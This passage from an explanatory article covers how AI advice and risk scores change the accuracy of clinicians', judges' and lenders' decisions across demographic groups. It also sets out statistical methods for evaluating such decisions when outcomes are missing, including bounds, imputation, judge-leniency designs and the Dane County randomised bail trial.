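| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

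With the biased model and no explanation, accuracy fell to 61.7%. Adding heat-map explanations raised accuracy by only 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may not have helped.

A hospital could easily overlook this harm because the bias depended on who the patient was. Suppose a model behaves like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. Based on the results without explanations, average accuracy would still improve as long as the bias affected fewer than about 20% of patients. With heat maps, the limit would be about 33%, because heat maps increased the gain from good advice and slightly reduced the loss from bad advice. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy could conclude that a model with heat maps was a success even if a quarter of its patients received worse diagnoses.

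Later research on explanations has had mixed results. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added, though 20 did worse with the explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heat map brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. These are average effects, so they do not show whether a better explanation would expose a bias against one group.

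Hiding doubtful predictions may work better than explaining them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with 259 clinicians whose choice of diagnoses and model follows Jabbour and colleagues. Withholding predictions that were likely to mislead reduced the harm from wrong advice, but clinicians missed more diagnoses.

### Equal gains for two patients with chest pain

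AI advice doesn't always help one group more than another. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 50 US doctors to watch one of two videos of a patient describing chest pain. A white man played the patient in one video and a Black woman in the other, using the same script. The doctors answered four questions about risk and treatment, and could revise each answer after receiving advice from GPT-4.

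Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the white male patient and from 63% to 80% for the Black female patient, about 18 points each. Every doctor received the same prepared advice for the first two questions, so this part of the trial isolates how doctors responded to it. They appear to have been about equally willing to change their minds for either patient.

The trial was too small to rule out a difference like the one among generalists in the skin experiment. A five-point difference would be only a fifth of a question per doctor, and only 25 doctors assessed each patient. The trial also used a single case and changed race and sex together, so opposite effects of race and sex could have cancelled out.

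The trial also cannot show whether AI would reduce or increase a disadvantage for the Black patient, because she started with none. Doctors were more accurate for her before they saw any advice, although an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in doctors' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that this difference may be because a researcher was watching the doctors over a video call.

### Judges who override risk scores

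Court records show how judges use advice in real cases. In many US courts, a judge deciding whether to release someone before trial sees a score for the risk that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again, but is free to ignore it.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that the score used in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013 added up points for 12 facts, such as two for an earlier misdemeanour conviction and seven for a new charge while another case was pending. Judges saw only whether the total was low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended that they set no money bail for people at low or moderate risk, so these people would not have to pay to leave jail. In the months before the law, about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges waived money bail in only 32% of them.

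Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimated how the recommendation affected judges' decisions by comparing cases just below the high-risk cut-off with cases just above it, before and after the law. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for people near the cut-off, although the risk scores had not changed. Albright attributes the increase to the recommendation making leniency safer for judges, who would no longer take all the blame if a released person committed a crime.

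However, judges did not follow the recommendation equally for all defendants. The Intercept (2020) describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail if the defendant was Black. According to the economist Megan Stevenson, judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as higher risk for Black defendants. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that the result was a wider racial gap in releases and no overall increase in releases. The lack of an overall increase can be consistent with Albright, because some defendants pay money bail and go home, so fewer money bail decisions need not mean many more releases.

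These findings don't establish whether Black defendants gained less than the other group or were made worse off. Judges may have become more lenient towards both groups but less so towards Black defendants, or they may have released Black defendants less often than before. A statewide gap could also arise even if no judge treated defendants differently by race, for example if the judges who followed the recommendation most closely worked in counties with few Black defendants.

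Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a risk score used for sentencing in Virginia. *Ghosting the Machine* summarises their results as showing that judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. This alone doesn't show that the score made things worse, since the judges may have been just as harsh without it. Following the score would have led to longer sentences for young people, but judges often departed from it in their favour.

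*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the wider research on judges and risk scores, including online experiments by Green and Chen. In these experiments, people who used a risk score predicted higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. The participants were not judges, but Green and Chen could control what information participants saw, which researchers cannot do when they study court records.

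The review concludes that judges override the scores often, that the scores have had at most modest effects on decisions, and that there is little evidence on when overriding improves decisions. A judge may know something important that the score leaves out, or may be reacting to something irrelevant, such as the defendant's manner. So a higher override rate for Black defendants shows unequal treatment of the same advice, but not how many overrides were mistakes. If a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court. Court records also rarely include comparable cases decided without the score, although a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, later provided them.

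### From experiments to actual patients

In all the medical experiments, the researchers decided much of what the AI would get right or wrong. Groh and colleagues corrected a model's errors artificially, Xu and colleagues selected the images, Jabbour and colleagues built a bias into the model, and Goh and colleagues prepared half of the advice beforehand. The experiments are therefore good at showing how people respond to a given pattern of errors, but they can't show how often actual patients in a particular group would encounter those errors.

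A hospital therefore needs its own figures for how often its AI would correct its doctors ($F$) and mislead them ($S$) in each group. It should be careful about using the switching rates $r$ and $w$ from an experiment, because the generalists' response to correct advice seems to have depended on the patient's skin tone and on how reliable the AI was.

The setting may also matter. Only three of the 16 studies that Ding and colleagues reviewed measured misdiagnosis in ordinary practice, and none took place where most patients have dark skin. Doctors in such places see far more disease on dark skin, so they might recognise the correct suggestions that the generalists rejected.

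## How can decisions be scored when some outcomes are never observed?

Some outcomes are missing because of the decision an evaluator wants to score. When a judge jails a defendant, for example, no one can observe whether the defendant would have come back to court. Lakkaraju and colleagues described this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Lenders have it too, since a bank sees whether an applicant defaults only if it approves the loan and the applicant accepts the terms. In medicine, a doctor often has to order a test before anyone knows whether the patient was ill. Medical statisticians call the resulting error "verification bias", and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces work on it to 1983.

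Court records can be used to check a judge's lenient overrides of a risk score, but not the harsh ones. If the score recommends jail and the judge releases the defendant, the defendant's later behaviour shows whether the judge or the score was right. If the score recommends release and the judge chooses jail, no one can observe how the defendant would have behaved if released. Where judges override more harshly for Black defendants, as the Kentucky research suggests, more of the evidence about those defendants will be missing.

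### Scoring only the cases with outcomes

The obvious shortcut is to score only the people whom judges released. How far this misleads depends on how many outcomes are missing and how different the missing cases are. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, write the relationship for people with the same recorded details as

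$$p = p_1 + \pi_0\,\delta$$

where $p$ is the offence rate if judges released everyone, $p_1$ is the rate among those they did release, and $\pi_0$ is the share they detained. The last term, $\delta$, is how much higher the rate would be among the detained than it is among the released.

Suppose a risk score gives 100 defendants in each of two groups a 30% chance of offending, which is the correct average for both groups. In each group, the half with steady jobs have a 10% chance of offending, and the other half have a 50% chance. The score doesn't use employment data, but judges hear about employment in court. They release everyone in the first group but only those with steady jobs in the second.

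The records then show offence rates of 30% and 10%. The score looks accurate for the first group and three times too high for the second. Someone who lowered it to 10% for the second group would encourage judges to release the people they now detain, half of whom would offend. A system trained on the same records to choose which cases to hand to a person could make the same mistake.

If judges had instead detained half of the second group for reasons unrelated to risk, such as prejudice, $\delta$ would be zero and the records would show the correct 30%. So the same difference in release rates can cause a large error or none, and evaluators can't tell from the records which has happened.

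Medical records can also err when analysts count untested patients as healthy. Suppose 10% of patients in two groups have a disease, and doctors test 80% of the ill patients in one group but only 50% in the other. The recorded disease rates are then 8% and 5%. A model that flagged every ill patient and no healthy ones would appear to raise false alarms for 2% of the first group and 5% of the second. Dropping the untested patients doesn't solve this. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* cites work by Corbin and colleagues showing that scoring only patients with known outcomes can substantially misstate how a model will perform in use.

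### Worst-case bounds for each group

Without assuming anything about the missing cases, an evaluator can still calculate a range for the offense rate if everyone were released. Suppose that 10% of released defendants offend in both groups, but judges release 90% of group A and only 50% of group B. In group A, 9% of all defendants are released and offend. If none of the detained 10% would have offended, the rate with everyone released would be 9%, and if all of them would have, it would be 19%. The same calculation gives a range of 5% to 55% for group B.

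| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 90% | 50% |
| Offence rate among the released | 10% | 10% |
| Released and offended, as a share of the group | 9% | 5% |
| Offence rate if judges released everyone | 9% to 19% | 5% to 55% |
| Judges' accuracy | 81% to 91% | 45% to 95% |

The range is as wide as the unlabelled share, which is 10 points for group A and 50 for group B. Ten times as many records would reduce the sampling error but leave this width unchanged. Statisticians call a quantity *point identified* if the data would determine it exactly given enough cases. These offence rates are not point identified, so the data give only bounds.

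The last row counts a decision as right if the judge releases someone who wouldn't offend or detains someone who would have offended if released. People who were released and did not offend make up 81% of group A and 45% of group B, so judges are right in at least those shares of cases. Because we can't observe what detained people would have done, the decisions to detain them could add anything from zero to the full share of people detained in each group.

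Counting only visible mistakes would give the wrong impression because it leaves out any detained defendants who would not have offended. These invisible mistakes could make up as much as 10% of group A and 50% of group B. The visible mistakes, released defendants who offend, make up 9% of group A and 5% of group B, so counting them alone makes judges seem to do better with group B.

Wide bounds can still help compare groups. The two accuracy ranges overlap, so the records alone do not establish that judges decide less accurately for group B. But for accuracy in group B to match that in group A, at least 72% of group B's detained defendants would have had to offend if released, even if nobody detained in group A would have. That is hard to believe when only 10% of released defendants offend, so judges are very probably less accurate for group B.

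### Filling in the missing outcomes

Narrower answers need assumptions. The simplest remedy is imputation, which predicts the missing outcomes from similar cases with known ones. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes two versions for lending, both of which estimate the risk of default from approved applicants. One uses the estimates as outcomes for rejected applicants only. The other uses them for all applicants, so an approved applicant who defaulted is assigned an estimated probability of default instead of the observed outcome.

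Both versions assume that, among applicants with the same recorded details, approval is unrelated to whether they would repay, and that every kind of applicant has some chance of approval.

The first assumption fails if loan officers act on something they didn't record. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains that one would also have to adjust for the unrecorded factors, which is impossible without data on them. In the example with steady jobs, imputation would give the detained half of the second group an offence rate of 10% instead of 50%. All of the error would fall on that group, because no outcomes are missing in the first.

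The second assumption fails if decision-makers almost never approve some kinds of cases. A common correction weights each approved applicant by how rare approval was for similar applicants. If a bank approves one in 20 applicants of a certain kind, each approved applicant counts as 20, so a single default can noticeably change the estimate for a small group. If the bank approves none of them, it has no observed outcomes to weight.

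De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections can fail even when the records contain everything relevant. They propose using the cases on which experts consistently make the same decision. This seems reasonable if the experts agree because of what they know. But experts who share a prejudice will also be consistent, so it would be risky to rely on their agreement for a group they may be treating unfairly.

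### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so the judges see similar groups of defendants but release different shares of them. A lenient judge's records therefore include outcomes for the kind of people a strict judge would have detained.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges in a method called *contraction*. Suppose two judges each handle 1,000 comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 56 offend. An evaluator has an algorithm detain the 200 people it considers riskiest among the lenient judge's 900. If 42 of the remaining 700 offended, the algorithm has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The outcomes for those 700 are on record because the lenient judge released them all.

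Contraction can't test a policy more lenient than the most lenient judge, and this limit may be much tighter for one group. If that judge releases 90% of defendants overall but only 60% of group B, contraction can't test a policy on group B that would release more than 60% of the group. If group B makes up 100 of the judge's 1,000 cases, the test for that group also uses only 60 outcomes. The simulated policy keeps in jail everyone the lenient judge jailed, even those the algorithm would have released. If the judge is prejudiced against group B, the test therefore excludes the people most affected by that prejudice.

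Arnold, Dobbie and Hull extrapolate from the judges' observed release rates to estimate how many defendants would offend if all were released. Suppose judges who release 50%, 70% and 90% of comparable defendants find that 8%, 10% and 12% of those they release offend. A straight line through these points reaches 13% at a release rate of 100%, only 10 percentage points beyond the data. In another group, judges might release 30%, 40% and 50%, and find that 6%, 8% and 10% offend. That line reaches 20%, but it extends 50 points beyond the data. If the true relationship curves upwards, the rate could be much higher, and the worst-case bounds allow up to 55%.

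Such "examiner designs" assume that cases are assigned to judges close to randomly within each group, and that the judge affects the outcome only through the decision to release. But a judge who also sends people to drug treatment may change how they behave afterwards, and if one group gets treatment more often, the resulting error will differ by group.

Analysts can also use the judges' decisions without extrapolating. Since the judges see comparable defendants, the true offence rate must lie within every judge's worst-case range. Suppose judges release 50% of group B on average, but the most lenient releases 80%, and 12% of those released offend. That judge's records alone put group B's rate between 9.6% and 29.6%, a much narrower range than 5% to 55%.

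### Do judges improve on the algorithm?

Kleinberg and colleagues used such comparisons in 2018 to argue that an algorithm could substantially outperform bail judges working alone. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges and an algorithm as a team, in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see the algorithm's recommendation and often override it.

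They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because a judge who detains more people will see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it. To find out what would have happened under the algorithm alone, they needed the misconduct rate of everyone with a risk score below a given cut-off, including people the judges had detained. They estimated this rate by extrapolating across judges, and repeated the process for cut-offs covering the whole range of release rates.

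The judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding at random. About 10% beat the algorithm, so for them the team was better than the AI alone. These judges resembled the rest in demographics and experience but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

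Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they split defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for the remaining defendants. The second check makes the main finding much more convincing. Judges may still treat defendants differently by race, even though the results were similar across racial groups. In a survey, the less skilled judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race when setting money bail, while the skilled ones cared more about mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

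Researchers can avoid some of these assumptions by randomising whether the judge sees the advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses this design in Dane County.

### How different could the missing cases be?

Most courts and banks will have neither an experiment nor randomly assigned decision-makers. An evaluator can then make an assumption between imputation, which sets $\delta$ to zero, and the worst case, which lets the missing outcomes be anything. With a method from Rambachan and colleagues, the evaluator states how much the missing cases could plausibly differ from the observed ones and gets the range of results consistent with that limit.

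In the example with groups A and B, an evaluator might assume that detained people would offend at between one and three times the rate of released people, so between 10% and 30% of the time. Then

$$\text{A: } 9\% + 10\% \times (10\% \text{ to } 30\%) = 10\% \text{ to } 12\%$$

$$\text{B: } 5\% + 50\% \times (10\% \text{ to } 30\%) = 10\% \text{ to } 20\%$$

Both ranges are far narrower than before, but group B's is still five times as wide as group A's.

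The factor of three is the weak point, particularly if the evaluator uses it for both groups. If judges detain members of group A only for very good reasons, the detained might, if released, offend at five times the rate of those who were released. Group A's true rate would then be 14%, outside its range. In group B, where judges detain half of all defendants, the detained may be hardly riskier than the released. Using the same limit for both groups comes close to assuming that judges select equally well in both, which is often what the evaluation is meant to test.

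One way around this is to calculate how different the missing cases would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The 72% in the earlier example is such a "breakdown" value. Rambachan and colleagues applied the idea to personal loans at a large Australian bank. When they ignored unrecorded differences between people who received loans and those who did not, a benchmark credit score looked more accurate for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated how large the unrecorded differences would have to be for that gap to vanish. People who know how the bank approves loans can judge whether differences that large are plausible, which is easier than guessing the missing outcomes.

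### An improvement that holds whatever the missing outcomes

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, test whether another rule would be more accurate than the current one in each of two groups without widening the gap in how often the groups receive a given decision. Where an outcome is missing, they assume that the current rule would have been right, which is the assumption most favourable to that rule. If another rule is still more accurate in both groups, it is more accurate whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

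Suppose a rule recommends detaining anyone with an old conviction, but judges often release such people. Two groups of equal size each contain 100 people with old convictions, and judges have released 80 from each group. Of those 80, 70 in the first group and 65 in the second did not offend.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Released, did not offend | 70 | 65 |
| Released, offended | 10 | 15 |
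| Outcome missing, assumed to offend | 20 | 20 |
| Errors if the rule detains all 100 | 70 | 65 |
| Errors if it releases all 100 | 30 | 35 |

Releasing everyone of this kind reduces errors by at least 40 in the first group and 30 in the second. If some of the 20 people whose outcomes are missing would not have offended, the reduction is larger. The detention rate falls by the same amount in both groups, so the gap between them stays the same.

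In a simple case like this, the guarantee requires that more than half of all such people in each group were released and did not offend. Suppose judges had released only 50 people in the second group, and 45 of them had not offended. Detaining all 100 could then be wrong in as few as 45 cases, and releasing them all could be wrong in as many as 55, so no guarantee would be possible. The method is therefore least likely to help a group when judges rarely release its members.

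It also covers only yes-or-no outcomes, counts all errors equally, and requires every kind of case to include some released people who offended and some who didn't. Failing to find a better rule doesn't show that the current one is good, because too many outcomes may be missing to tell. Liu and colleagues also derive methods that allow for sampling error, but these assume that recorded details explain which outcomes are missing. They haven't yet applied any of this to real data.

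### When the recorded outcome is a poor proxy

Worst-case bounds account for missing outcomes but assume that the recorded ones are correct. They can therefore be wrong when courts record only arrests, because some offences never lead to one. Suppose that the 10% in the example counts arrests, and that police arrest everyone who offends in group B but only half of those who offend in group A. Then 20% of released defendants in group A actually offend, and the group's offence rate if everyone were released would be between 18% and 28%. The earlier range of 9% to 19% overlaps with this one only between 18% and 19%.

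A model trained on these records would learn to predict who gets arrested. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, a defendant's address may help predict arrest even if it is unrelated to offending. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* disputes the common view that a risk model should use all available data.

*The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* argues that observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased recording. It suggests checking against other outcomes or running a dedicated experiment. Angelova and colleagues took the first approach and found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which don't depend on where police patrol.

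Proxies can also help, if they are available for everyone. A bank that rejected a mortgage application may still see whether the applicant later defaulted on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues show how to turn this into bounds, assuming that card defaults match mortgage defaults as often among rejected applicants as among approved ones with the same details. This assumption could easily fail for a group with little access to credit, because people without cards can't default on them. Guerdan and colleagues have also worked on proxy outcomes under selective labels, but their approach assumes that the recorded data account for past decisions.

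### When treatment settles the outcome

In intensive care, a decision can leave the outcome needed for scoring unobserved, even when the patient's record looks complete. Many patients are in a coma after a cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies. The hospital records a death, but scoring a prediction model requires knowing whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment.

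*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 such patients at one US hospital. The relevant outcome was known for 1,068, of whom 726 recovered. For the other 1,429, doctors had limited treatment, or another crisis such as multiple organ failure had intervened. Counting all of these as failures to recover would teach a model to predict when doctors limit treatment. If doctors then limited treatment because the model predicted that a patient would not recover, they would help to make that prediction come true.

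The study's figures give worst-case bounds on the share of patients in a subgroup who would have recovered with continued treatment. Among patients whose hearts had started in a rhythm that an electric shock can often correct, the outcome is missing for about 42%, and the range is 50% to 92%. Among patients whose hearts had shown no electrical activity, the outcome is missing for about 67%, and the range is 12% to 79%. The study therefore has the least evidence about the patients for whom doctors tend to be most pessimistic.

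Three to five specialists reviewed each of the 1,429 cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued. Most estimates were 1% or less. Shen and colleagues then trained neural networks that gave different weights to these estimates and to the known outcomes.

| Model | Ranking score, known outcomes (AUROC) | Squared error, known outcomes (Brier score) | Average distance from experts' guesses |
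|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate alignment with experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong alignment with experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The ranking score is the chance that a model gives a patient who recovered a higher probability of recovery than one who didn't. The three models have practically the same ranking score, but they would lead to very different advice for families. The model trained only on known outcomes was trained on a group in which 68% recovered, so it gave fairly high chances to patients whom the experts considered almost hopeless. The strongly aligned model lowered the predicted chances of nearly everyone, including patients who did recover. Its squared error was 0.407, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every patient a 50% chance.

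Nobody can say which model is closest to the truth for the 1,429 patients. Shen and colleagues stress that the experts may be wrong, and their guesses probably share some of the bias in the records, because specialists base their expectations on patients they have treated. If hospitals usually withdraw support from a certain kind of patient, few specialists will have seen one recover.

Average agreement with the experts can also hide a failure in one subgroup. For some patients, every expert who reviewed the case put the chance of recovery above 1%, a threshold that matters in decisions about life support. The strongly aligned model came closest to the experts on average, but it lowered the predicted chance of recovery for these patients along with everyone else.

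## Can an experiment measure the gain in each group despite missing outcomes?

The methods described so far either make assumptions about the missing outcomes or give only a range. Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring only how much AI advice changes the quality of a judge's decisions. They randomly choose which cases the judge sees with advice, so the missing outcomes cancel out of the comparison, both overall and within each group.

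### Randomising the advice

The example is a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a court official decides soon after an arrest whether the arrested person must pay cash bail to leave jail. In a random half of cases, the official also sees a risk score and a recommendation. The official makes the decision in every case, so the trial never lets an untested algorithm decide whether someone goes free.

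The design needs three assumptions:

- Assignment is unconfounded, which means that among cases with the same recorded details, showing the advice has nothing to do with how the defendant would behave or how the judge would decide. Random assignment guarantees this.
- There is overlap, so every kind of case has some chance of landing in either half. In Dane County the chance was 50%.
- The advice affects the outcome only through the judge's decision. This would fail if a judge told a defendant about a high score and the warning changed the defendant's behaviour.

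None of these assumptions concerns the judge's reasons. Unlike imputation, the design therefore works even if judges act on things that nobody records.

### Why the missing outcomes cancel

A false negative here is a released defendant who offends, and a false positive is a detained defendant who would not have offended. (For simplicity, "detained" stands for having to pay cash bail and "released" for not having to.) If a false negative costs 1 and a false positive costs $k$, the classification risk is

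$$R = P(\text{released, offends}) + k\,P(\text{detained, would not have offended})$$

The court's records give the first probability but not the second. However, every defendant who would not offend if released is either released or detained, so

$$P(\text{would not offend}) = P(\text{released, does not offend}) + P(\text{detained, would not have offended})$$

Nobody knows the left-hand side, but it is the same in both halves of the trial, because random assignment puts the same mix of people in each. If the first term on the right falls by seven percentage points when judges see the advice, the second must rise by seven. Writing $\Delta$ for the value with advice minus the value without it, the change in risk is therefore

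$$\Delta R = \Delta P(\text{released, offends}) - k\,\Delta P(\text{released, does not offend})$$

Both terms now come from the records, so the data determine the change in risk exactly, apart from sampling error, even though they don't determine the risk in either half.

The same steps work within any group that the evaluator can define before assignment. Unlike the worst-case bounds, the estimate does not become a wide range when judges detain much of the group.

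### One subgroup, worked through

Suppose a subgroup has 1,000 cases in each half of the trial.

| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 800 | 700 | −100 |
| Released, offended | 120 | 90 | −30 |
| Released, did not offend | 680 | 610 | −70 |
| Detained | 200 | 300 | +100 |

The misclassification rate rose by four points, even though offending among released defendants fell from 15% to 12.9%. Judges released 30 fewer people who went on to offend, which removed 30 errors. But 70 fewer people went free without offending, so judges must have detained 70 more people who would not have offended, which added 70 errors.

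The records don't show how many errors judges made in total. If none of the 200 people detained without advice would have offended, judges made 320 errors without advice and 360 with it, a difference of 40. If all 200 would have offended, judges made 120 errors without advice and 160 with it, which is the same difference.

Advice reduces the risk in this group only if $30 > 70k$, so a false positive must be less than 0.43 times as bad as a false negative. Someone who thinks detaining a person needlessly is as bad as releasing a person who offends should not show judges this advice.

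The advice helped judges find riskier people. Of the net additional people they detained, 30% would have offended if released, twice the rate among those released without advice. But if detaining someone who would not offend is as bad as releasing someone who would, detention is justified only when the chance of an offence is above 50%.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, shows that the change in risk depends on two figures that evaluators often track already. With the terms rearranged, it is

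$$\Delta R = (1+k)\,\Delta P(\text{released, offends}) - k\,\Delta P(\text{released})$$

In the example with equal costs, this is 2 × (−3) + 10 = 4 points. D'Amour also notes that the two kinds of error may harm different people. In lending, the lender loses money when a borrower defaults, while wrongly refusing a loan harms the applicant. A lender who chose $k$ without consulting applicants would probably set it too low for them.

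The experiment measures how much each group gains, but not which group gets more accurate decisions to begin with. It also gives only a range for the change in the false positive rate, which is, among people who would not offend, the share whom judges detain. In the example, between 680 and 880 of every 1,000 people would not offend, so the 70 extra false positives raise that rate by between 8.0 and 10.3 percentage points.

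Chance also still matters. With 1,000 cases in each half, the margin of error on the four points is about six points either way.

### Why the algorithm alone gets only a range

Comparing judges with the algorithm alone is harder because the algorithm doesn't make the decisions in either half of the trial. D'Amour had the same difficulty while consulting for a microlending company, which had no repayment records for applicants the AI would have accepted but a loan officer had refused.

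In the worked subgroup, suppose the algorithm would release 600 people in each half and detain 400. Judges dealt with the 600 as follows.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released, offended | 50 | 40 |
| Released, did not offend | 450 | 480 |
| Detained, outcome unknown | 100 | 80 |

Judges without advice also released 300 of the 400 people whom the algorithm would detain. Of those 300, 70 offended and 230 did not, so the algorithm would make 160 more errors than the judges on this group. On the 100 people with unknown outcomes, it would make 100 fewer errors if none would have offended and 100 more if all would have. The algorithm alone is therefore worse than these judges by between 60 and 260 errors, or 6 to 26 points.

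The other half of the trial narrows this range. It shows that at least 480 of the 600 would not offend, so at most 120 would. The judges without advice released 50 people who offended, so at most 70 of the 100 they detained would have offended. This lowers the upper limit from 26 points to 20. In this group, the judges beat the algorithm whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

With only one half of the trial, the width of the range is $1+k$ times the share of cases in which the judge detains someone the algorithm would release. The range is narrow when such cases are rare, even if the judge often releases people the algorithm would detain. It will be wide for any group that judges often detain against the algorithm's advice, as Kentucky judges seem to have done with Black defendants.

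In Dane County, judges with the score set cash bail against a recommendation of release in only 7.4% of cases, so the range can be at most about 15 points wide if both kinds of error are weighted equally. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in Utah, where judges set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 46.1% of cases with the score and 52.7% without it. By the same arithmetic, the range in Utah would be roughly 90 points wide, too wide to be useful.

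### The trial in Dane County

The risk score in both trials is the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a person's age and criminal history but not race or sex. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A second formula combines these ratings with local policies to produce a recommendation.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests. White men made up 40% of the cases, non-white men 39%, white women 13% and non-white women 8%. Seeing the recommendation lowered the share of cases in which judges went against it from 30.1% to 24.5%, and the shift was clearest for white defendants and for male defendants. The share of defendants who had to pay cash bail stayed at about 25%.

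Their decisions did not become measurably more accurate. The researchers found no significant change in the misclassification rate, false negatives or false positives for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They also found none when they analyzed white, non-white, male and female defendants separately.

The researchers describe these estimates as relatively precise, but that overstates the precision for the smaller groups. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for new crimes is about 7 points either way for the whole sample and about 14 for women, who make up a fifth of it. The advice could therefore have helped or harmed women as much as it did groups in many of the medical experiments without this trial detecting it.

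The score alone recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and following it would have produced more unnecessary bail than the judges' decisions. This difference appeared in every group and for all three outcomes, though it was not significant among white or female defendants for missed court dates and new crimes. For non-white defendants, the score's overall misclassification rate was also significantly higher than the judges' for new crimes and for violent crimes. False negatives generally did not differ significantly.

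Whether the extra bail makes the score worse overall depends on the weight given to a false positive relative to a false negative. The last column shows how large that weight must be before the data favour judges deciding without the score over the score alone.

| Outcome | Share of cases | Judges better if a false positive costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 18% | 1.63 |
| New crime | 25% | 1.78 |
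| New violent crime | 5% | 0.35 |

If the two errors are weighted equally, only the result for violent crime favours the judges in the sample as a whole. That result is partly due to how the comparison is set up. The recommendation is meant to guard against all three risks, so recommending bail because of missed court dates counts as an error when violent crime is the only outcome measured. The data did not favour the score alone at any weighting the researchers tried.

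Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm at the same release rate and found that most judges did worse. The Dane County result seems to contradict this, but that comparison takes the recommendation as it stands, so the result depends on both how well the score ranks people and how strict the county's formula is. A less strict formula based on the same score might have done better.

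With this design, evaluators can later test other algorithms on the same data. The researchers gave Llama 3, an open-weight language model from 2024, the facts that go into the score and asked it to decide. It was also harsher than the judges and would have imposed more unnecessary bail in every group. This result is weak evidence about current models, particularly if they could read the whole case file.

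### The final results

Those figures come from interim data covering about 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the researchers' summary of the full trial, confirms that the score changed decisions modestly. Among defendants rated 5 for the risk of a new crime, for example, 45% were released without cash bail when officials had the score, compared with 58% when they didn't. Most of the difference was in bail of $500 or less.

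Defendants behaved about the same with or without the score. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without it, and there were no significant differences in violent crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Danser and colleagues also found no harm. The summary compares outcomes but not classification errors, so the accuracy estimates by race and sex are still based on the interim cases.

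The county planned to print the score for every eligible defendant from January 2020 without waiting for these results (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*). The two-year follow-up had barely begun by then.

Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations for the lack of any effect, but regard neither as certain. The score may predict badly in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Or cash bail may hardly affect behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave without cash bail but not with it.

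### Advice that works in other ways

The assumption that advice affects outcomes only through the decision may not hold in practice. The analysis treats the decision as a choice between cash bail and release, but officials in Dane County can also order monitoring or drug tests, and the recommendation covers the level of supervision. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the score. If advice leads a judge to supervise some released defendants more closely, they may offend less even though the bail decision is the same.

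A variation on the worked subgroup shows how the formula can overstate the gain. Suppose judges release the same 800 people with and without advice, but closer supervision when advice is given cuts the number who offend from 120 to 90. Offences by released defendants fall by three points, and the share released without offending rises by three. The formula then gives a three-point fall in false positives as well, for a total gain of six points. But judges detained the same people in both cases, so false positives cannot have changed.

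If judges order more supervision for one group than another, this error will also make the advice look more useful for that group. An evaluator could reduce the problem by recording supervision as part of the decision, but this would leave fewer cases for each comparison.

### Judges who learn from the score
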